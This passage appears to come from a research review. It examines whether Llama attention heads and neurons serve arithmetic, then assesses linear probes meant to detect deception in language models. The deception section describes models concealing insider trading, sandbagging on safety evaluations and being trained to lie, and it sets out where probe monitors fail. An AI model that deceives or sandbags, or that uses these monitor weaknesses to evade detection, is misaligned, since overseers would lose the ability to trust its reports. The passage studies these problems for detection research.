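In Li and Subramani's study, addition was the only task that was damaged far more than other tasks when its circuit's exclusive components were removed. Arithmetic is therefore a good candidate for a capability with its own dedicated components. Several groups have looked for such components in closely related Llama models with eight billion parameters, and their results can fill in much of the table of predictions for "these heads serve arithmetic".

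### Finding heads by removing them at random

Testing every head in Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark, but Bair and colleagues needed only 100. In each run, they set a random selection of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy. They then estimated which heads best explained the differences in accuracy between runs. A head probably matters if accuracy tends to fall when it is off, regardless of which other heads are off.

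Let $y$ be the list of accuracies from the $M$ runs, and let $\Phi$ be a table in which $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated effects $\hat{x}$ of removing each head are

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term is small when the effects predict the accuracies well. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 runs, many different values of $x$ would predict them equally well. The second term is the sum of the absolute effects multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero. Statisticians call this method the Lasso.

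The method assumes that few heads matter and that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. Each run in the search for math heads removed about 2% of the heads, so each head was removed in about two of the 100 runs. On average, any given pair would be removed together in about 0.04 runs (100 × 0.02²), so the search has almost no chance of finding two heads that compensate for each other's removal.

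Bair and colleagues used 100 word problems from GSM8K to search for math heads, then removed the five with the most negative effects. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points from 78.5% on the full GSM8K test and by 60.2 points from 85.3% on Arithmetic, a dataset of bare sums. The average of four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points and left Arithmetic accuracy unchanged. Replacing the math heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar drops (36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 on Arithmetic). The larger drop on bare sums suggests that the heads contribute more to the sums in a word problem than to reading the story.

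Most of the effect comes from two heads. Bair and colleagues list the top five heads from seven searches on this model, four with GSM8K and three with Arithmetic. L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13 appear in all seven lists, and 16 different heads fill the other 21 places. Removing only L16H21 and L15H13 lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. There is little reason to label the other three heads in any list, since another search would probably return different ones.

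The label also fails in the smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing its five GSM8K heads reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 32.9% to 10.1% but barely changed accuracy on Arithmetic (51.7% to 49.7%). A search that used Arithmetic instead of GSM8K found five entirely different heads. Bair and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads, which might explain this, but their GSM8K results show no clear trend with model size. The relative drop in accuracy was 69% in the 1B Llama model, 62% in the 3B model and 52% in the 8B model. In the Qwen models, it was largest in the middle size.

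### Missing comparisons

The general benchmarks are HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU. Few of their questions require the model to handle numbers. MMLU does include some mathematics subjects, so reporting its scores by subject would be an easy further test.

Code would be a better near neighbour, because programs are full of numbers that the model has to copy and keep track of. Bair and colleagues' appendices give results for each benchmark, but the cells for the math heads' effect on code, swearing and rhyming are empty. None of the top five coding heads in Llama-3.1-8B is also a top math head. This is only weak evidence that the math heads don't affect code, because a head outside the top five could still matter a good deal.

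Bair and colleagues call heads that affect nearly everything *universal heads*. They exclude these from the lists of task-specific heads, which is part of the reason removing the remaining heads does so little damage to general benchmarks. Without the universal head L1H29, the model repeats one sentence when it tries to solve a GSM8K problem, and it answers every question in one coding benchmark with a function that checks for prime numbers. Removing another universal head, L1H31, reduces accuracy on Arithmetic from 85.3% to zero. It also reduces the score on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, to zero and lowers HellaSwag by 47.8 points, but it lowers MMLU by only 0.2 points. A researcher who compared only Arithmetic and MMLU would wrongly call L1H31 an arithmetic head.

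Whether a head seems specific to one capability depends on which benchmarks are used for comparison. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one of the apparent hazardous-knowledge heads found with WMDP changed scores on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge by less than two points, so without MMLU the head would have seemed specific to hazardous knowledge.

Bair and colleagues call it a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head, but even that label may be too broad, because ARC Challenge also has multiple-choice questions that require knowledge. The difference probably arises because standard evaluation software tests whether the model picks the right letter in MMLU and WMDP, but compares the probabilities of the full answers in ARC. The head may therefore help the model answer with a letter. Bair and colleagues found no similar head in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the top five heads for each part of WMDP lowered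 accuracy by at most 3.2 points.

Nobody has reported a comparison for the math heads that serves the purpose MMLU served here. It would need a task that has numbers and short answers, as arithmetic does, but requires no calculation.

### Fetching numbers or adding them

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found L16H21 and L15H13 among the six heads of their addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. They patched activations between four-token prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A random set of five heads and a random set of six would share only 0.03 heads on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. A third math head from one of Bair and colleagues' searches, L13H18, belongs to the multiplication circuit.

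The agreement is good convergent evidence because the prompts, interventions and output measures all differ. It also suggests that the newer model inherited many of its weights from the older one, as head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that, at the final token, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the operator. A head can pass on only the information at the positions it attends to. The model processes text from left to right, so the position of the first number can't contain information about the second, and L16H21 can't be passing on a finished sum. The position of the second number could contain information about the first, but the circuit worked just as well when the researchers stopped earlier heads from moving information there. L16H21 and L15H13 each seem to copy a single number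 to the end of the prompt, where later layers use it.

Other methods support this reading. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, distinguished heads that attend to numbers from heads that attend to symbols and words such as "+" and "plus". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers. Head L16H21 attended to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and L15H3 to the third.

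He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement, made of thousands of simpler units, for each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For "36 + 62 =", three units transfer information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits 4 to 6, and the third for last digits 6 to 8. The only number that activates all three is 36. Three more units do the same for 62. They also report that about a quarter of their units are spread over several ordinary heads, so a whole head may not be the natural component to label.

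The best causal test comes from Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*. They took pairs of sums that shared one number and transplanted the output of an entire attention layer from one sum to the other. Transplanting layer 16's output moved the answer towards that of the other sum when the first numbers differed, and transplanting layer 15's output did so when the second numbers differed. If layer 16's output contained the finished answer, transplanting it should have worked in both cases. L16H21 and L15H13 are in these layers, but the transplants also included the 31 other heads in each layer.

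The label "fetches operands" therefore fits the evidence better than "does arithmetic". It also explains why the heads are necessary but not sufficient, since the model must bring the numbers together before it can add them, and must then still compute the sum.

Nikankin and colleagues claim that six heads suffice for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they kept all the MLP blocks and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over arithmetic prompts, which can still signal that the task is arithmetic.

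Their measure of sufficiency is lenient too. It uses the correct answer's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) divided by the highest logit. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 19.5 and a wrong one has 20, so the ratio is 0.975, and suppose the ratio is 0.5 when everything is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then $(0.975 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.95$, even though the model gives the wrong answer.

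It is unclear whether the heads move only operands. They might move any number, or whatever tokens the current task requires, like the head in Llama-3.2-3B that attends to digits in sums and to names in other sentences. Asking the model to repeat the first of two numbers, with and without L16H21, would help show whether that head also moves numbers outside arithmetic.

### Neurons that favour certain answers

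The calculation probably happens in the MLP blocks. Nikankin and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onward, after the numbers had reached that position. They also patched individual neurons and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. For "226 − 68", it slightly boosts 158 along with other numbers. Neurons that follow different rules boost other sets of answers, and 158 becomes the most probable answer because it belongs to many of these sets. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, as opposed to a step-by-step algorithm or memorising each sum.

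To test the claim, the researchers removed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other sums. This is a good test because it checks a detailed prediction about which sums should lose the most accuracy.

Their finding that 91% of the important neurons follow some rule is less convincing. To test a rule, they take the sums that activate a neuron most, as many as there are sums satisfying the rule, and assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of them satisfy it. Half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to that property would still reach about 50%. For a rule about a narrow range of results, an unrelated neuron would reach only a few percent, so the same threshold is lenient for some rules and strict for others. Applying the procedure to unimportant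 neurons would show how often a neuron matches one of the many available rules by chance.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons for a calculation when its format changes. They gave three Llama models each calculation as an equation, a line of Python code and a short word problem, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included more. Removing the shared neurons severely reduced faithfulness in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The models had to answer immediately, so they could not turn the word problem into an equation first, as they can in GSM8K.

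Naganna and colleagues also used the shared neurons to repair mistakes. They chose calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another, then copied the neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

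They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit. But the repair doesn't show where the fault began. It could work through neurons in the last layers, which carry the answer, even if the mistake started much earlier, for instance when an attention head failed to fetch a number from the story. Their experiments don't test this possibility because they leave the attention heads intact.

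A neuron shared across formats can have a different role in each. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of rule in all three formats, although partial matches were much more common. The important neurons also differ between operations. Nikankin and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 54% between the sets for two operations. That is far more overlap than the less than 1% expected by chance, but a large share of the "arithmetic neurons" still matter mainly for one operation.

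Baeumel and colleagues instead grouped neurons by digit, looking for those whose activity distinguishes between additions in the units, tens or hundreds column. They then copied each group's activity from one sum to another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed exactly as intended in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, using the best of seven cut-offs for each group. When the new digit should have come with a carry, the model usually changed the digit without carrying, so something outside these groups probably handles carries.

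The digit groups are far from sparse, together containing an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer examined. They are this large because the selection criterion is whether a neuron's activity differs between sums, not how much the neuron affects the answer. The groups can also overlap with the bag of heuristics. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 is equally a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9, and a neuron for even results depends only on the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit-by-digit processing. Ranges that cross a hundreds boundary, such as 180 to 220, would help distinguish the two accounts, because no single digit defines them.

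### Numbers arranged in shapes

A third line of work describes the arrangement of activations instead of individual neurons. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), models represent numbers on a generalised helix. In a simple helix with period $T$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$\left(a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right).$$

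The first coordinate grows with the number while the other two trace a circle. If $T = 10$, numbers with the same last digit have the same position on the circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by combining rotations, which they call the Clock algorithm. For 7 + 8, the angles are 252° and 288°. They sum to 540°, the same position as 180°, which corresponds to a last digit of 5.

A model can represent concepts in a circle without calculating by going round it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and so could count round a cycle of twelve. The features it uses have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. This result also extends the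 convergent evidence, since the same mechanism adds numbers in a question that contains no written sum.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far and separates four claims that people often treat as one. For a concept such as the last digit of an answer, it tests whether a probe can read the concept, whether the activations form a particular shape, whether the shape belongs to this concept rather than a related one, and whether the output depends on the shape. The experiments cover two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, at several layers and with three ways of preparing the activations.

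Of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, 89% were readable before the activations were adjusted. Where one shape was clearly better than the alternatives, it was always a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes) or a torus (a product of two circles), both refinements of the earlier helix. Of the 1,330 cases with a verdict on ownership, only 19% had a shape of their own, and 46 (3.5%) passed all four tests.

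Kumar and colleagues test whether a shape belongs to a concept by removing the directions for related concepts and fitting the shape again. They compare its fit with that of a smooth curve without repeating parts. If the shape's advantage over the curve grows after the removal, they call the shape owned, and otherwise inherited. This rule makes some results almost inevitable. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21. Removing the representation of 21 also removes the separation between last digits, so the researchers expect the shape to be inherited. Calling 81% of shapes inherited therefore doesn't mean that they are errors or play no part in the calculation. Interventions affected the output about as often for owned shapes (41%) as for inherited ones (42%).

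Removing the directions occupied by a shape lowered accuracy modestly, by an average of 7.7 points and by only 2.0 points for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Each intervention targeted one concept at one layer, so the model may have recovered the information from elsewhere. These results support labels such as "represents the first number on a ribbon" in a minority of cases, but they don't show that the model adds by moving along the ribbon.

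### The completed table

The heads in this table are L16H21 and L15H13. The neurons are the groups in the middle and late MLP layers.

| What varies | The two heads | The neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Supported: heads found with GSM8K problems also matter for the Arithmetic dataset. | Supported on sums not used in the search. |
| Wording | Partly supported: they matter for equations and short questions, but the evidence on stories is unclear. | Supported for equations, code and short stories. |
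| Operation | Supported: they belong to the circuits for all four operations. | Partly contradicted: many matter mainly for one operation. |
| Near-neighbour tasks | Untested | Untested |
| Answer format | Untested with a matching template | Untested |
| Errors | Untested | Untested |
| Transplanted activity | Supported for the attention layers that contain them. | Supported by repaired mistakes and changed digits. |
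| Search method | Supported: ablation and patching find both. | Untested: nobody has compared the sets from different searches. |
| Training history | Untested | Partly supported in another model, Pythia-6.9B. |
| Related models | Partly supported: they matter in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. | Untested |

The GSM8K result doesn't show whether the heads matter for processing the story itself, because models usually solve these problems by writing out equations, and the heads may matter only at that stage. Naganna and colleagues report that the attention routes Mamidanna and colleagues found for direct sums failed on word problems and code.

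Nikankin and colleagues tested copies of Pythia saved during training and found that removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero in every copy. But the earliest of these could already do arithmetic well, so they didn't observe whether the neurons began to matter as the ability appeared.

The related models are not an ideal test either, because the later training probably included mathematics.

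None of the results for the heads in Llama-3.1-8B contradicts the arithmetic label outright, but heads that only carry numbers would also pass every test that these heads passed. The attention patterns suggest that the heads fetch numbers rather than calculate with them. On the present evidence, the narrowest accurate label for L16H21 and L15H13 is "heads that copy the first and second numbers of a short arithmetic question to the position of the answer". For the neurons, it is "late MLP neurons that raise the probability of answers with particular numerical properties in arithmetic prompts".

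## Testing the claim that a probe detects deception

Researchers could test the arithmetic labels without first settling what arithmetic is, because everyone agrees that 36 + 62 is 98. To test a "deception probe", they need some replies in which a model is deceiving someone and others in which it isn't. There are no agreed answers for sorting these replies, so researchers have to decide what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

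### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Several different things can look like deception in a transcript:

| Case | Example | What it requires of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The model writes that the Sun goes round the Earth. | Nothing. The statement only has to be untrue. |
| Error | It writes this because it has the facts wrong. | No belief that the statement is false. |
| Lie | It writes this although it knows better. | A belief that the statement is false. |
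| Deceiving without lying | Asked whether its code passed the tests, it replies that it ran them twice. | An aim of making someone believe something false. |
| Role-play | It says that the Sun goes round the Earth while playing an ancient astronomer. | Disputed, because the character and the default assistant believe different things. |
| Disobedience | It answers in round brackets when the user asked for square ones. | Nothing to do with truth. It only has to break an instruction. |

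*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Deception in this sense doesn't require a lie. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of an American court case in which a Mr Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also held personal accounts, and his answer suggested that he hadn't.

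Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define lying in *Did you lie?* as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and acknowledge that everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. Taken literally, their definition counts sarcastic remarks as lies.

Nobody can observe a model's belief directly, so researchers infer it from the answers the model gives elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, answers incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply but leaves out lies that nobody asked for. It also assumes that the model believes the same thing in both contexts, but Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes instead of making it lie.

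### Doubts about beliefs and aims

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann question whether the internal states that probes detect are beliefs. As Berger describes the problem, these states may track whether statements are true without playing the role in a model's deception that beliefs play in a person's. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones misclassified the same statements when they were negated. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France also rejects "Paris is not in France", so those probes can't have been measuring only belief.

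Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a model's aims. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise have learnt a reflex. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the model's evidence about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match, to tell a reflex from a strategy. For example, a dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner probably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

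Role-play is harder to resolve by experiment. Models have seldom deceived anyone in their default assistant persona, so many researchers put them into stories that call for deception. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is attempting to deceive or only following instructions. They conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They think workarounds such as reading the model's written reasoning help but are not enough on their own.

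These doubts apply to low scores as much as high ones. If the "lies" in a test set are reflexive responses, a good deception probe should not flag them, and a low score would not show that the probe fails to detect deception.

### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the probes that many later studies use as a baseline. For one probe, they told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and supplied the same true statement as its reply both times. They then trained a logistic regression to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. Because the replies were identical, the probe could learn only from the effect of the instruction. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe was trained on fragments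 such as "The blue whale is the", which could still end truthfully or falsely. They trained another probe on simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie.

The tests were much more realistic than the training data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading in one scenario and deliberately did badly on safety evaluations in another. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. This is good convergent evidence, because these scenarios have little in common with training fragments about topics such as whales.

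Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at the same false-alarm rate. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs. But even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the corrected probe would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 replies, of which fewer than one, on average, would be real.

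The 1% also applies only to chat that has nothing to do with deception, and honest replies about deception are a harder test. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same study, suggests that the probe may partly detect text *related* to deception. For example, it flagged the model's honest confessions to an earlier deception. In other errors, the individual token scores were reasonable but their average gave the wrong result, and some errors had no obvious explanation. The role-play probe separated honest replies from deceptive ones but could not separate deceptive replies from ordinary chat.

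GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes when given only the transcripts. The deception in these tests was therefore probably visible in the text, and the high AUROCs don't show that a probe can detect deception that a reader would miss.

### Truth against obedience

When a model behaves honestly, its true statements are usually also its most likely ones and the ones its instructions call for. A probe that tracks likelihood or obedience can then be mistaken for one that tracks truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed tests in which truth, likelihood and obedience do not coincide.

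Three models gave 8,916 replies by answering 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in the role of one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a medieval physician or a phrenologist. The prompt alone is enough to identify the false replies, because only the characters say false things. A second comparison removes this clue by placing both replies to each question after the character's prompt. The true reply is then unlikely and goes against the prompt.

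Three smaller datasets each set truth against one other property:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a quiz award points for wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer far more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open whether the reply should agree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

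On each of these, a probe that tracks truth has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that tracks only the competing property has an AUROC of 0. The researchers compared their own probe with eight earlier ones, including one in two versions. These are the results on Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe learnt from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
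| New probe: statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
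| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

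Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below chance on compliance, often nearly always ranking the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.000 on persona belief, so its direction seems to be reversed in general.

The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both replies after the default assistant's prompt, so the low scores with the character's prompt don't arise merely because the researchers supplied the replies.

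For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly to the chat version of the true-and-false statements, and labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. With the topics held constant, this raised the score on compliance from 0.105 to 1.000 and the score with the character's prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. The researchers acknowledge that success on those two tests is unsurprising, because the added questions deliberately set truth against obedience and likelihood. The results on the role-play replies and on persona belief are stronger evidence, because the added questions contain no characters.

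Across Llama and two Gemma models, the new probe never scored below 0.900 on the role-play replies. But passing the three smaller tests doesn't guarantee a high score on those replies. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, yet only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. Some nuisance variable that the three tests don't cover must affect it.

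### Why training on honest replies is not enough

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how a probe can come to track obedience even if the researcher fits it correctly. In its experiments, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the task is to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Listener | True value | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
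| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the required answer are always the same in these conversations, so a probe for either would receive the same labels. The study calls this *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $A$ for the truth on these conversations has an AUROC of $1 - A$ for the required answer.

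In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learnt from rewards to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

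Probes trained on conversations with allies don't always follow the required answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at identifying the truth. Testing on more conversations with allies can't show whether a probe follows the truth or the required answer. Two probes with perfect scores on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

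The prompt states the secret value, so even the successful probes may read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, one model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model whose deception is still undiscovered.

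### Falsehoods that mislead nobody

A model can also say false things openly, as a joke or a game. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested the instruction-pair and role-play probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on such replies. They counted these replies as honest, so any that a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

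Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of sarcastic remarks, answers in a game of "wrong answers only", and lines that the model recited as an actor. When the model paraphrased or translated deceptive lines, the probes flagged less than 36% of its outputs. The probes therefore respond to more than the presence of a deceptive message, possibly to whether the model delivers it in character. Paraphrasing and translating also change the words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking in character.

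The role-play probe flagged 96% of the statements made by a medieval peasant whose false beliefs are part of the role, while the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. No probe could fully satisfy both groups of researchers on such cases. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues count the peasant as honest, but von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a medieval physician who makes similar claims, since a user would receive the same misinformation.

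### Deception that the training data leave out

Obedience is an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. His other threat to validity, construct underrepresentation, can arise if the probe's training data contain only some kinds of deception.

Berger wrote three answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a lie, and a misleading answer that isn't false. Asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the model might reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B chose the misleading answer for 74 and 67 of the questions when Berger asked them to deceive without lying and gave two examples. Berger then trained truth probes on either single statements or short dialogues, and tested each probe on the same format. These are the shares of answers that the probes flagged:

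| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Probes trained on dialogues did better, and Berger suggests that they may pick up deceptiveness as well as falsity. But many of the misleading answers, like the one about predators, don't address the question, so a probe with access to the question might be responding to irrelevance. Testing it on harmless answers that are true but irrelevant would help rule this out.

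Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the token. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the pair explained 71.0%. The researchers infer that the probes capture an intention to deceive, not particular content. The percentage alone doesn't establish this, because changing the wording can introduce a different confound as easily as a different intention. Probes for evaluation awareness depend on wording in a similar way.

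Their evidence for using several specialised probes comes from ten test sets. The usual instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. The gain was largest on questions that pressure the model to deny facts it knows, where the usual probe scored 0.374 and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one of these examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The usual probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. This is the same kind of failure as on the compliance test.

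The figure of 0.797 overstates how well the specialised probes perform, because the researchers chose them after seeing the results. In a fairer check, the probe that did best on half of each test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial data for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the usual one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85. Matching a probe to a threat can therefore help, but a probe labelled "forgery" may measure almost the same thing as one labelled "white lies".

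Most of these probes learn from instructed deception, but a monitor has to detect deception that nobody requested. Luikham compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so as the spontaneous cases. The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous deception separated instructed deception from honesty with an AUROC of 0.999. The best AUROC for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous cases was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous cases.

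That is substantial agreement between two ways of producing deception. But when Luikham tested probes on distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on instructed cases correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The probes might therefore support a general deception label but not a label for one type of deception. The results come from a single model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous cases. A person who checked 120 replies agreed with its labels 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

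### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on requested lies and on lies they trained into a model. One detector is a language model that reads the target model's written reasoning. Another asks unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and classifies the target model's answers by their probabilities. The other two are the instruction-pair probe and the "Did you lie?" probe.

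To test the detectors on requested lies, researchers took questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. Across 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general capability index. This could be because more capable models represent their own lies more clearly. They may also follow instructions to lie more consistently, which would make the labels cleaner and raise the scores without any change in the representation.

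To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues first had to show that their models believed the opposite of what they said. They surveyed seven families of existing models with trained-in hidden behaviours and found only limited evidence of such beliefs, so they built 13 new models from two Qwen models. Some of these act on the belief that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When such a model translates "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it uses the feminine form of the verb and explains in its written reasoning that it did so because of the user's gender. Acting on a belief in a task that doesn't ask about it is much better evidence that a model holds the belief than a single contradictory answer.

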